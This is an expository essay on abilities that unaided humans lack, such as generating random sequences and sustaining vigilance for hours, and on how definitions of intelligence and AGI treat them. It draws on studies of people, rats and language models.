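# Tasks beyond human ability and whether they count as intelligence

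## Tasks people cannot do, and what intelligence has been taken to mean

Some mental tasks are too hard for almost everyone but easy for quite simple machines. People who try to produce thousands of random digits soon fall into habits, whereas a program of a few lines can generate digits that pass the usual statistical tests of randomness. People watching for rare events start to miss them after a while, but a smoke detector samples the air day and night without getting worse at it. A third task, guessing the next word of a text, matters more to artificial intelligence (AI) because language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by doing it.

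Hardly anyone calls the random-number program or the smoke detector intelligent. Perhaps these abilities have nothing to do with intelligence, or perhaps people formed the concept around what people can do and never had to consider other abilities. The answer has some practical importance because researchers now judge AI systems by definitions of intelligence that mostly use human ability as the standard.

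### Degree and kind, aided and unaided

A machine can be superhuman in degree or in kind. It is superhuman in degree when it does something people can also do, but better or faster. Chess is the standard example, since Magnus Carlsen plays it very well and programs play it better. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it. A machine is superhuman in kind when it does something that no unaided person can do at any useful level.

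Published scales tend to group tasks that machines do better than people with tasks that people cannot do at all. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Its top level, "Superhuman", means outperforming all humans. This level includes the chess programs AlphaZero and Stockfish, and also AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, something nobody can do by looking at the sequence. Most of the lower levels are percentiles among adults who have the relevant skill, so where no adult has the skill, there is nobody to compare a system with. The same table puts calculator software at level zero, "No AI", even though it outperforms everyone at arithmetic.

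The line between a difference of degree and a difference in kind can be blurry. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives 317 times 913 as a calculation that most people cannot do in their heads, though some can. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) counts multiplying ten-digit numbers among the problems to which the human intellect is not adapted. For nearly everyone, the task goes from difficult to hopeless somewhere between three digits and ten.

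With pencil and paper, though, the same people can multiply ten-digit numbers, even if it is tedious. Tools make just as much difference in the other cases. Anyone with a ten-sided die can produce random digits, and a smoke detector can monitor a house while everyone in it sleeps. Claims about what people cannot do therefore need the word "unaided", which here means without pen, paper, dice, computer or any other tool. They also need to be about one person, since guards working in shifts can keep watch all night even if no single guard can stay alert that long.

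Once tools are allowed, it is hard to say where human ability ends. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that better technology keeps raising human performance, and with it the standard a machine must meet. At the extreme, people could match any superintelligence by building one and using it. The paper therefore fixes the comparison. It places AGI at roughly the level of the median individual today, and requires artificial superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Neither of the two opening tasks is superhuman by the second standard, because the experts' 2010 computers could generate random numbers and monitor sensors.

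### Easy, hard and impossible

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorts tasks by how hard they are for people. Easy tasks, such as walking or understanding speech, come naturally. Hard tasks, such as playing Go or the violin, take talent and effort, and many people never master them. People mostly ignore impossible tasks because they do not know about them or do not think they are important. Yampolskiy holds that unaided people cannot do these tasks at all and are unlikely to learn. Specialised AI or other computer methods could already do all of Yampolskiy's examples by 2020: estimating a face from a voice or from DNA, recovering a password from the sound of typing, using a light bulb as a microphone, and identifying a person's sex, age and smoking status from a photograph of the retina.

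The retinal example comes from *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017). The Google team trained neural networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks distinguished men's eyes from women's with an AUC of 0.97. (AUC is the chance that a system, given one male and one female eye, ranks the two correctly; random guessing scores 0.5.) Their age estimates were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with about seven for guessing the average age every time. They were much worse at identifying smokers, with an AUC of 0.71.

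A 2023 experiment by Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, published in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, largely answers whether people were unable to do this task or had just never been shown how. They trained their own network on a few thousand images, studied visualisations of what drove its decisions, and wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female retinas differ. Nine held up on 100 new images, and five of those held up again on another 400. For instance, male eyes had longer and more branched blood vessels and a darker region around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.

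The team then showed pairs of images to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such images, and asked them to pick the man's eye in each pair. The ophthalmologists got 51.6% right and the novices 52.0%, and neither score was reliably different from guessing. After about fifteen minutes of instruction and practice, both groups got about 66% right.

On pairs, the percentage of right answers measures the same thing as AUC, so these scores can be compared with the networks', allowing for the different images. After their lesson, people did about as well as the network it came from, which scored 0.66 and 0.73 on its two test sets, and far worse than Google's. Years of clinical experience gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare the task to sexing day-old chicks, which was long thought to require great experience but which novices learned quickly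 once someone explained which feature to look for. The difficulty seems to lie in finding out where to look. In Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), Ipek Oruç, who led the research, takes the remaining errors as a sign that there are more differences to discover.

So at least one task on Yampolskiy's list was impossible only for people nobody had taught to do it. Whether 66% is a "useful level" is debatable, and it is now unclear whether the example shows a difference in kind or in degree. A later paper, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, still describes a patient's sex as something ophthalmologists cannot detect above chance, which is true only of those who have not had the fifteen minutes of training.

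Other candidates seem stronger. Yampolskiy quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts the million or so nerve fibres running from each eye to the brain and inserts a device that reconnects them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but the visual cortex has mostly local wiring, which suits a picture whose neighbouring points arrive side by side. LeCun is confident that even an infant with this device would never learn to see as well as other people. A computer network that connects every input to every unit would be unaffected by the shuffling. Nobody has run the experiment, but here the obstacle is how the brain is built, which no tip about where to look would change. Yampolskiy also suggests proving that a task is impossible by estimating how fast a person can take in the material and showing that 120 years would not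 be enough to learn it. That would be a strong argument for any task that met the test, though the paper does not work through a case.

### Four families of definition

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Four families of definitions cover most of what matters for machines, and they treat the random-number program and the smoke detector quite differently.

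The first family of definitions relies on mental tests. The bluntest version, from the psychologist Edwin Boring in 1923, is that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. A less circular version uses the *g* factor, the common factor extracted statistically from the positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. These definitions don't settle whether either machine is intelligent, because a smoke detector cannot take a test and the tests, as Chollet notes, contain only tasks that people can perform. Some older psychology does mention attention. F. N. Freeman's definition, which Legg and Hutter include, lists span of attention and alertness among the components of intelligence.

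A second family of definitions is based on success at goals across many environments. The best known is Legg and Hutter's own, distilled from the rest: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They have also expressed it as a formula. The definition does not refer to people. The program and the smoke detector would each earn little credit, because each succeeds at one goal in one narrow setting. But a broadly capable agent that could also randomise and keep watch would do better than one that could not, in environments that reward those abilities.

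Chollet, who represents the third family, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system started with and how much practice it had. The program and the detector acquire no skills, so by this definition they have no intelligence, however well they perform. In the retinal case, Google's networks learned from nearly 1.8 million images, while the people in Vancouver needed a short presentation and fifty practice pairs. But this comparison makes the people look more efficient than they were, because the researchers had already found out what to look for, and had needed a network to do it.

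The fourth family of definitions, which includes most recent definitions of AGI, requires an AI to match humans across human tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits this into ten components, taken from a theory of human mental abilities and weighted at 10% each. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) likewise starts from a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. A machine may exceed human performance, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, but it gets no extra credit for doing so. These definitions leave out abilities that people lack altogether, so the program and the smoke detector get no credit for theirs.

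The families overlap, and Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions differently, by whether they require a system to do tasks or to learn them, and by whether their scope is anything at all, anything important, or only what humans can do. Scope decides whether abilities that people lack can count. Their own proposal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, includes such abilities because it requires a system to be able to learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and also to fill the gaps where people are incapable.

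### Three questions in one

Asking whether such tasks "count as intelligence" means asking whether people really cannot do them, whether doing them shows intelligence, and whether a definition of intelligence should include them.

The first question is factual, and experiments can settle it or at least narrow it down. The answer depends on what tools and how much teaching people get, as the ophthalmologists found. The second concerns what a performance reveals about whoever or whatever produced it. If someone recited a million digits without a pattern, people would want to know what was unusual about that person's mind. If a program produced the same digits, they would reveal little except that somebody knew how to write the program. The third is partly a matter of choice, because people want definitions for different purposes. A psychologist who compares schoolchildren has no use for an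 item that every child fails, but the same item could be very useful to someone trying to foresee what an AI system might do.

Someone can consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the other two. For example, they can accept that no unaided person will ever match a random-number generator, deny that the generator is at all intelligent, and see no reason to include random generation in a definition of intelligence. Most people would probably say something close to this if pressed.

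Other combinations make sense too. Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of their score to storing long-term memories and another tenth to speed at simple tasks. People don't call a hard disk intelligent because it stores things, or a calculator intelligent because it is quick. An ability can evidently be part of a definition of intelligence without being a sign of intelligence by itself. Yampolskiy uses a yes to the first question to argue that human beings are not general intelligences. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that a smoke detector is intelligent.

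## Generating random sequences: people, programs and language models

The word "random" has several meanings, and whether people can produce random sequences depends on which one a researcher has in mind.

True randomness is a property of the process behind a sequence. In *Can People Behave "Randomly?"*, Neuringer (1986) defines a process as random when all outcomes and combinations of outcomes are equally likely and knowing the earlier outcomes does not help an observer predict the next one. Dice come close to this, as does radio static, which Angelike and Musch (2024) take as their standard in *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences*. Nobody can confirm true randomness by looking at the output, because a fair process is as likely to produce 1-2-1-2-1-2-1-2 as 1-1-2-2-2-1-1-2, even though the alternating sequence looks less random.

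Statistical randomness is a property of the sequence itself. A sequence is statistically random, relative to a set of tests, if it passes them. For example, the tests may check that all digits come up about equally often, that all pairs of digits do too, and that runs have the lengths expected by chance. A pass is always provisional because, as Neuringer points out, the same sequence may fail another test.

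Cryptographic pseudorandomness concerns what an outsider can predict. It applies to generators, which are programs that stretch a short secret starting value, the seed, into a long string of bits. An attacker may know the program and see every bit so far, but does not know the seed. The generator is cryptographically pseudorandom if no efficient program can then guess the next bit noticeably more than half the time. In symbols, every efficient predictor A must satisfy

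Pr[A(b₁, …, bₖ) = bₖ₊₁] ≤ ½ + ε,

where ε becomes negligible as the seed gets longer. The word "efficient" matters, because a predictor with unlimited time could simply try every seed. For a seed of 128 bits, that would take up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts.

### A generator small enough to work by hand

A toy example of a pseudorandom generator is the rule x → (5x + 3) mod 16. It means: multiply the current number by 5, add 3, divide by 16 and keep the remainder. From the seed 7, the first step gives 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves 6. The next step gives 5 × 6 + 3 = 33, which leaves 1. Carrying on produces

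7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4

and then 7 again, after which the whole cycle repeats.

At a glance the list looks irregular. If numbers from 8 up count as heads and smaller ones as tails, it becomes TTTHHHTHHHHTTTHT, which has eight heads and eight tails and could easily pass for coin tosses. The list looks irregular because multiplying by 5 spreads nearby numbers apart and taking the remainder brings them back into the same small range, which mixes large and small numbers.

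Yet anyone who knows the rule and one number can write down all the rest. Someone who knows only that the rule has the form (ax + c) mod 16 can work it out from the first three numbers, 7, 6 and 1. The sequence changes by −1 and then by −5. Because c cancels out of these changes, the second is the first multiplied by a, so a is 5. Dividing 5 × 7 = 35 by 16 leaves a remainder of 3, and the next number is 6, so c is 3. Even someone who has never heard of such rules might notice that odd and even numbers alternate, or that each number is 4 more than the one four places earlier (counting 0 as following 15).

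Programmers call this a linear congruential generator. Neuringer used a full-sized one as the standard that human subjects had to match. With large enough numbers, the cycle becomes very long and the output passes many statistical tests, but the same kind of algebra can still predict it. The output can therefore be statistically random without being cryptographically pseudorandom. Cryptographic generators use more complicated rules designed to prevent such prediction, but these are still fixed rules that a computer follows step by step.

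### What people produce

In the usual experiment, researchers ask people to imagine drawing numbers from a hat, putting each one back, and to say or type the digits they draw. People tend to repeat digits too rarely, choose digits close to the previous one, and keep going up or down for too long.

Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024) found the same habits when they asked people for random heights of British men or women (*Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*). They shuffled each person's answers 10,000 times to see what chance alone would give.

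| | People's sequences | Same answers, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Same height twice in a row | .015 | .043 |
| Step to an adjacent height | .22 | .07 |
| Change of direction | .47 | .65 |
| Average size of a step | 9.98 | 18.42 |

Three different numbers can come in six orders, and in four of them the second number is the largest or the smallest, so a random sequence should change direction about two-thirds of the time. The shuffled sequences came close to this rate, but people changed direction less than half the time.

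These habits make people only moderately predictable. In *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation*, Shteingart and Loewenstein (2016) had 30 people each produce a sequence of 1,000 heads and tails, then fitted a model to each person to predict every choice from the few before it. These models were wrong 39% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single model for everybody was wrong 46% of the time, because some people switch between heads and tails too often and others not often enough, so the two biases largely cancel in the average.

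The differences are large enough to identify people by their sequences, which would be impossible if they rolled dice. In *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation* (Schulz, Baier and colleagues, 2021), 115 adults spoke 300 digits at one per second, then did so again after a 40-minute break. The researchers measured how common each short pattern of digits was in each sequence, counting similar patterns as partial matches (such as 3-4-2-1 for 4-3-2-1). They then checked whether two sequences by the same person resembled each other more than two by different people. With patterns of six digits, the AUC, the same measure as for the retinal photographs, was 96.5%. Preferences for particular single digits were enough for an AUC of 92%, even though the instructions had told people to use all digits equally. Results were similar for 20 people who came back a week later. Birth dates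 were no more common than expected by chance, and neither were phone numbers or postcodes in the 20 people who supplied them, so Schulz and colleagues conclude that each person has their own procedure for generating digits.

People's ability to generate random sequences also varies with age. For *Human behavioral complexity peaks at age 25*, Gauvrit, Zenil and colleagues (2017) collected short sequences online from 3,429 people aged 4 to 91. They made up 12 coin tosses and 10 rolls of a die, guessed 10 cards, pointed 10 times at one of nine circles, and blackened cells in a three-by-three grid. The quality of their responses peaked at around 25, declined slowly until about 60 and fell faster after that. Neither level of education nor field of study made any difference. The researchers note that higher mental abilities in general follow a similar curve, and they treat random generation as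 a good way to estimate those abilities. However, scores on the five tasks were only weakly to moderately related, and scores on the grid task were almost unrelated to the others.

### Where the patterns come from

One explanation, the inhibition account, is that people must suppress their own habits. In this account, numbers form a network in memory, with strong links between, say, 3 and 4. Left unchecked, the network would produce something close to counting. A controller blocks the strongest links and monitors the output, and the patterns that remain are those it failed to block.

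In the psychologist Alan Baddeley's schema account, people follow learned routines such as counting up in twos. They monitor the output, and when it stops looking random they switch to another routine. Patterns appear because people have favourite routines and do not switch often enough.

Castillo and colleagues propose more generally that the brain uses local sampling whenever it deals with probabilities. Statisticians often use this method to explore a range of possibilities, taking each new sample a short step away from the last. In the long run the samples cover the range in the right proportions, but neighbouring samples are similar. If the brain works this way, people who try to be random will mostly take small steps. Adding momentum, a tendency to keep going in the same direction, also explains why they seldom change direction.

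The accounts make different predictions about unfamiliar material. If old habits cause the departures from randomness, these should shrink when people randomise things they have only just learned. Castillo and colleagues taught people new sets of syllables arranged in a row or a grid, and the participants still repeated themselves far too rarely (.04 against .15 expected). They also moved to a neighbour too often with the row (.46 against .29), but not with the grid. Local sampling also predicts that people can imitate an uneven distribution, whereas the other two accounts assume that people aim only to be unpredictable. Most people produced heights closer to a bell curve when asked to follow the real distribution than when asked for an even spread, although several produced a bell curve both times.

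This is good but inconclusive evidence for local sampling. People could have turned the order of a row of syllables into a habit while learning it. In a comparison of computer models, local sampling with momentum fitted the data better than a model of the schema account, but the comparison left out the inhibition account because nobody had built a model of it.

There is also a good deal of evidence that the task takes effort. In *The role of the working memory storage component in a random-like series generation*, Biesaga and Nowak (2024) had people produce 120 binary choices, and those who could see their latest choices on the screen kept up their initial quality for longer. In a second study, people with a larger working memory, the store that holds a few items in mind at once, produced more complex sequences. This fits accounts in which people monitor what they have just said. Biesaga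 and Nowak also cite the psychologist Yaakov Kareev, who argued that people would do better if they could remember either everything or nothing. If they remembered nothing, each choice would be independent of the earlier ones, as it is with a die. But people remember the last few items and try to correct for them, which creates a pattern.

### Whether people could learn to do it

By the 1970s most researchers had concluded that people do not behave randomly, and some had concluded that they cannot. Neuringer objected that nobody had tried to teach them, so their failure was little evidence about whether they could learn.

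Neuringer asked seven students to press two keys "as randomly as possible" in blocks of 100. At first, each failed between two and five of five statistical tests. He then showed them after every block how their scores compared with a computer generator's, and gave them advice. After 166 to 483 blocks, which took less than six hours on average, all seven were indistinguishable from the generator on all five tests. In a second experiment, four high-school students reached the same result on ten tests, with a stricter criterion and little advice. On eight other tests they had never trained on, two of them passed all eight and two passed six.

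However, when Neuringer joined each student's last 60 blocks into one sequence of 6,000 responses, all four students failed every test for patterns spanning four or five responses. Their responses had become more random in general, but had improved most on the features the feedback covered, which were mostly neighbouring responses and short runs. The skill also faded somewhat without feedback. Only two of the seven in the first experiment still passed all five tests, although the seven failed one test on average, compared with four before training. Neuringer thought that longer training might remove the remaining patterns, and reported that he himself had learned to produce digits that passed 30 tests.

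People can also run a generator in their heads, as Neuringer mentions. The toy rule above would work for 16 numbers. A better one, usually credited to the mathematician George Marsaglia, starts from any two-digit number below 59. Each step multiplies the last digit by 6 and adds the first digit, and the last digit of each result is the output. Starting from 23, the results are 20, 02, 12, 13, 19, 55, 35, 33 and so on, which gives the output 0, 2, 2, 3, 9, 5, 5, 3. The rule returns to its starting number after 58 steps, and it produces the immediate repeats that people normally avoid. Longer cycles need harder arithmetic, and a person who makes a mistake or loses their place has in effect started again from a new seed. The method still counts as unaided, because it needs no pen, paper or dice.

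Whether a sequence counts as random also depends on the measure. Angelike and Musch, who collected 200 digits each from 830 people to compare such measures, explain how two reasonable ones can disagree. Shannon entropy, in its simplest form, measures only how evenly the symbols occur, so 1-2-1-2-1-2-1-2 gets the highest possible score. Algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence, and by that measure the same sequence is very simple ("repeat 1-2 four times"). The measures that psychologists traditionally use cover blocks of at most two digits, whereas the identifying patterns that Schulz and colleagues found are up to six digits long. By algorithmic complexity, a million digits from a pseudorandom generator are far from random, because a short program and a seed are enough to reproduce them. This rarely shows in practice, since no method can calculate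 algorithmic complexity in general and researchers have to estimate it.

The wording of the task affects how random people's sequences are. According to *Instruction effects on randomness in sequence generation* (2023), people produced the most random sequences when told to choose irregularly or to imagine tossing a coin.

The claim that people cannot generate random sequences is too strong when people with some training make a few hundred choices and are judged by the usual tests. It is much easier to defend for long sequences, or when a program checks for any pattern. Machines are better than people only in degree on short sequences, so the argument for a difference in kind depends on long sequences and strict tests.

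### Rats that stop trying to win

In some games, a player's best strategy against a strong opponent is to be unpredictable, and animals seem able to do this. Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, let rats choose between a left and a right port while a computer tried to predict each choice from the earlier ones. The rat could get a reward only if the prediction was wrong. Choosing at random would earn a reward half the time against any opponent.

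Against a weak opponent, the rats earned rewards on about 42% of trials in the first session, and some later reached 60%. Random choice can't earn 60% in the long run, so these rats must have found and exploited a weakness in the opponent. The strongest opponent used a machine-learning method that combined many faint trends into one prediction, and against it the rats' choices became much more evenly spread over all possible patterns.

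The rats might still have been trying to outwit the computer in a more elaborate way. To check, the researchers secretly changed the game so that one pattern, such as left-left-right, always earned a reward. A rat that repeated the pattern perfectly would be rewarded on 33% of trials, and a rat choosing at random on about 16%. Rats that had previously played a moderately strong opponent reached about 24% within three sessions. Those that had played the strongest opponent stayed at 14.5%, no better than chance, although they had come across the winning pattern about as often at the start. They had apparently stopped attending to what earned a reward.

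Tervo and colleagues traced the switch to the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that helps build models of how a situation works. The rats did not need this region to choose randomly. Boosting a particular chemical signal to it made the rats stop using experience to guide their choices, and suppressing the signal made them start again. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* (2019) describes people similarly turning to nearly random choices after a loss.

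This seems to complement Kareev's observation. People who try to sound random monitor what they say and tire themselves out, while the rats became less predictable by no longer using what they had learned. The rats did not have to pass Neuringer's longer tests, so their choices may have contained patterns that the computer missed. But near-random behaviour evidently does not always require more mental work.

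### Language models

A language model calculates a probability for every candidate for the next word, and ordinary software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. To name a random digit, a model therefore only needs to give all ten digits the same probability, but most models give some digits higher probabilities than others.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated these probabilities exactly for 18 families of openly available models, using requests for a random whole number in ranges up to 1–100. Each score was the share of probability that would have to move to other numbers to make the spread perfectly even, so an even spread scored 0. In 15 families, Ansari could compare the base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the version that developers had trained further to follow instructions. The further training made the spread less even in all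 15. In one small Google model, the score for numbers from 1 to 30 rose from 0.135 to 0.966, and when the answer had to begin straight away, practically all the probability was on 17. One base model scored 0.063, which is nearly even. In the same analysis, 200,000 numbers from a cryptographic generator scored 0.004.

People share some of these favourites. In four older surveys covering 1,770 people, 28.4% chose 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9, and 7 was also the most common choice between 1 and 10 in most of the instruction-trained models. Other favourites seem to come from instruction training. Base models chose multiples of 10 about as often as chance would predict, while the instruction-trained versions almost never chose them.

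Language models also repeat themselves when asked for several numbers at once. Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, asked six commercial systems 200 times each for six different numbers from 1 to 49. There are nearly 14 million possible combinations, and the chance of seeing any combination twice in 200 fair draws is about one in 700. Yet each system's most common combination made up between 22.5% and 68% of its answers, and one system produced only eight different combinations in 200 attempts. Two systems from different companies had the same most common combination: 7, 14, 23, 31, 42, 48. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of AI output. The study did not rule out that some providers had stored and reused earlier answers, which would exaggerate the effect.

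In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, including coin tosses and bell curves. When a model produced 1,000 values in one response, the median model passed a statistical test on 7% of the distributions and the best on 40%. When each value came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution. Within a single response, a model can use the numbers it has already written to balance later ones, as people do. Separate requests make each value independent, like the roll of a die, but leave the model no way to correct for biases in its probabilities. The problem also affects practical tasks. When asked to write multiple-choice questions with the right answer placed at random, one model put it at C 54.6% of the time and at A only 4.5% of the time.

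*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 448 tasks, which include shuffled lists and word problems as well as named distributions. The best model's answers were statistically acceptable on 32.6% of the tasks after 100 attempts at each. An ordinary Python generator that followed the correct procedure scored 100%. Letting the models reason before answering added between zero and four percentage points. Sampling unlikely words more often helped the best model somewhat, but mostly made a weaker one produce more extreme values. The tests cover models from the first part of 2026 and earlier. Newer ones may do better, although Żatuchin still found in September that models strongly favoured particular answers.

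### With and without code

Zhao and colleagues note that developers who need random numbers from a language model usually have it write a short program that calls a standard generator. The model only has to recognise that the request calls for random numbers, write a line or two of code and pass on the result. Its biases about numbers don't affect the result, because the generator picks every number. A model that keeps returning the same lottery ticket could return a different one every time if it used this method.

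Whether the model can generate random numbers then depends on whether a code interpreter counts as part of the system. The model fails alone but succeeds with the interpreter, just as people fail unaided but succeed with a ten-sided die. Zhao and colleagues regard the code as a workaround. They think a model that needs outside help for even basic distributions has learned to describe randomness without learning to generate it, and they compare this with efforts to make models do mathematics without a calculator.

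The comparison with a calculator is less clear than it looks, because a language model in use already has a random generator attached, the software that draws each word. Nearly every chatbot includes this software, and without it the same request would get the same answer every time. The models lack a flat set of probabilities for the software to draw from, although Ansari's results suggest that some came close to this before their developers trained them to be helpful. Abaskohi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models were bad at sampling directly from a required distribution but could turn random numbers supplied from outside into samples from it. A model's score can therefore go from almost nothing to perfect, depending on where the line is drawn between the model and its tools.

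Someone who needs fair lottery numbers only cares whether the model and its code together produce them. The model's failure without code is still evidence about the model itself, as is whether it uses code without being told.

### What random output reveals about its source

People have to work hard to generate random sequences. Angelike and Musch report that when people do this alongside another task, they do worse at both, and that people with schizophrenia or brain injuries produce more stereotyped sequences than healthy people do. Psychologists therefore use the task to measure working memory and the ability to hold back an automatic response. A person who does well at it has probably kept track of recent choices and resisted some habits.

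A generator has no habits to resist. The toy rule stores one number and does one small calculation at a time, and its thousandth number is no harder to produce than its first. Full-sized generators of the same kind beat every untrained person in these studies, but it would be a mistake to credit them with good working memory or strong self-control. We can infer those abilities from people's output because people all have similar limits and mostly do the task in similar ways. Even for people, the inference can fail, because someone who runs Marsaglia's rule shows skill at mental arithmetic, and someone who has spent 30 hours with Neuringer's feedback shows the effects of practice.

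Results from language models make the inference look even weaker. On UnpredictaBench, a model with two billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, scored 17.7%, while the generally far more capable GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 15.2% and 4.7%. Scores did correlate with the usefulness of models' answers on two creativity tests, at between 0.65 and 0.78, but that comparison covered only seven models.

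Judged only by the digits produced, a few lines of code would rank above every person and every language model. But the digits do not show whether their source can recognize when a situation calls for a random choice and find a way to make one. A person who reaches for a die can do both, and so can a model that writes a random number generator, but the die and the generator cannot.

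## Keeping attention on one task for hours

People usually miss more rare events the longer they watch for them, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It is one of the most reliable findings in attention research, but after more than 75 years researchers still disagree about why it happens and what exactly gets worse.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943, the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators in its aircraft were missing German submarines (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). Mackworth imitated the operators' work with a pointer that moved around a plain white dial, one step every second. Observers had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) gives the rate as 12 jumps in 20 minutes, while other sources give 12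 per half-hour. At either rate, no more than one movement in a hundred was a double step.

Some observers did this for two hours without a break. In the results that Mackworth published in 1948, their detections fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly. Others rested for half an hour after the first half-hour, and their performance recovered completely.

Mackworth also tried to keep people alert during the two hours. One group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. They did worse than usual while waiting, but improved sharply after an hour, when the message came telling them to try harder. Another group could see on a second board when an aircraft was entering a danger zone, and expected more signals at that point, but this made no difference to how well they did.

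In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of the research since Mackworth, Klein and Feltmate (2025) add that telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to be attentive had no effect. They count the telephone call as an interruption, so the ringing may have helped more than the advice. According to Noyes, shorter working periods also helped, as did amphetamines for a while.

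The decline may be smaller than commonly thought. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) combined the results of 37 studies. When the signal stayed in one place, like a spot of light, the loss was small and nearly all of it occurred within about 35 minutes. The loss was larger for moving signals such as Mackworth's pointer, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. Teichner also complained that most studies gave people too little practice and averaged their results over periods too long to show the fastest changes.

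### Two ways to miss a signal

An observer who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling signals from other events, or more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory, which Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*, separates these possibilities.

In this theory, every event gives the observer some evidence that it is a signal. The amount varies from event to event, following one bell curve for signals and another for non-signals. Signals give more evidence on average, but the two curves overlap. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold called the response criterion. The report is a hit if there was a signal and a false alarm if there was none.

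Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations. Researchers calculate it as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 85% becomes 1.04 and 5% becomes −1.64.

Suppose someone detects 85% of signals at the start of a watch and gives false alarms on 5% of other events. Sensitivity is then 1.04 + 1.64, or about 2.7. Later, the hit rate drops to 70%. Whether sensitivity has also dropped depends on the false alarm rate at that point.

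| | Start | Later, if only caution has grown | Later, if only sensitivity has fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 85% | 70% | 70% |
| False alarms | 5% | 1.6% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Threshold, above the average non-signal | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

If false alarms have fallen to about 1.6%, the observer can tell signals from non-signals as well as before but requires more evidence before reporting a signal. If false alarms are still at 5%, the observer's threshold for reporting has not changed, and signals have become harder to tell from non-signals. Researchers who count only hits cannot tell which of these has happened.

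Researchers often report the criterion as c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages. A fall in sensitivity can raise c even if caution has not changed, because the midpoint moves closer to the non-signals. Here c starts at 0.30 and rises to 0.81 if only caution has grown, or to 0.56 if only sensitivity has fallen.

A bigger problem is that most people give very few false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1% while hits fall from 85% to 70%, sensitivity stays at 3.6. But among 75 non-signals, the observer will probably give no false alarms, either early or late. The formula does not work with a rate of zero, so researchers replace it with a small number such as 1%. Sensitivity then seems to fall from 3.4 to 2.9, although the observer has only become more cautious.

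### The dispute over what gets worse

Klein and Feltmate trace the disagreement to 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that their observers had become more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague concluded that theirs had become less sensitive.

In the late 1970s, Raja Parasuraman proposed that both could be right, with sensitivity falling only if events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one experiment, some people listened for a tone slightly louder than the usual one, which meant remembering the usual loudness. Others listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which required no such memory. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, but sensitivity fell only for people who listened for the louder tone at the faster rate. But a 1995 review of 42 studies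 found that sensitivity also fell in many other kinds of task.

In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that low false-alarm rates could have produced many of these losses. They asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. Most of the other words were for objects, but some people also saw occasional words for other animals, which were easier to mistake for targets. Sensitivity seemed to fall when they calculated it from all the words, but not when they calculated it from only the targets and the confusable words. Fraulini et al. replied in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al* (2017) that this kind of experiment was unsuitable for measuring such changes. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignored a large part of the literature.

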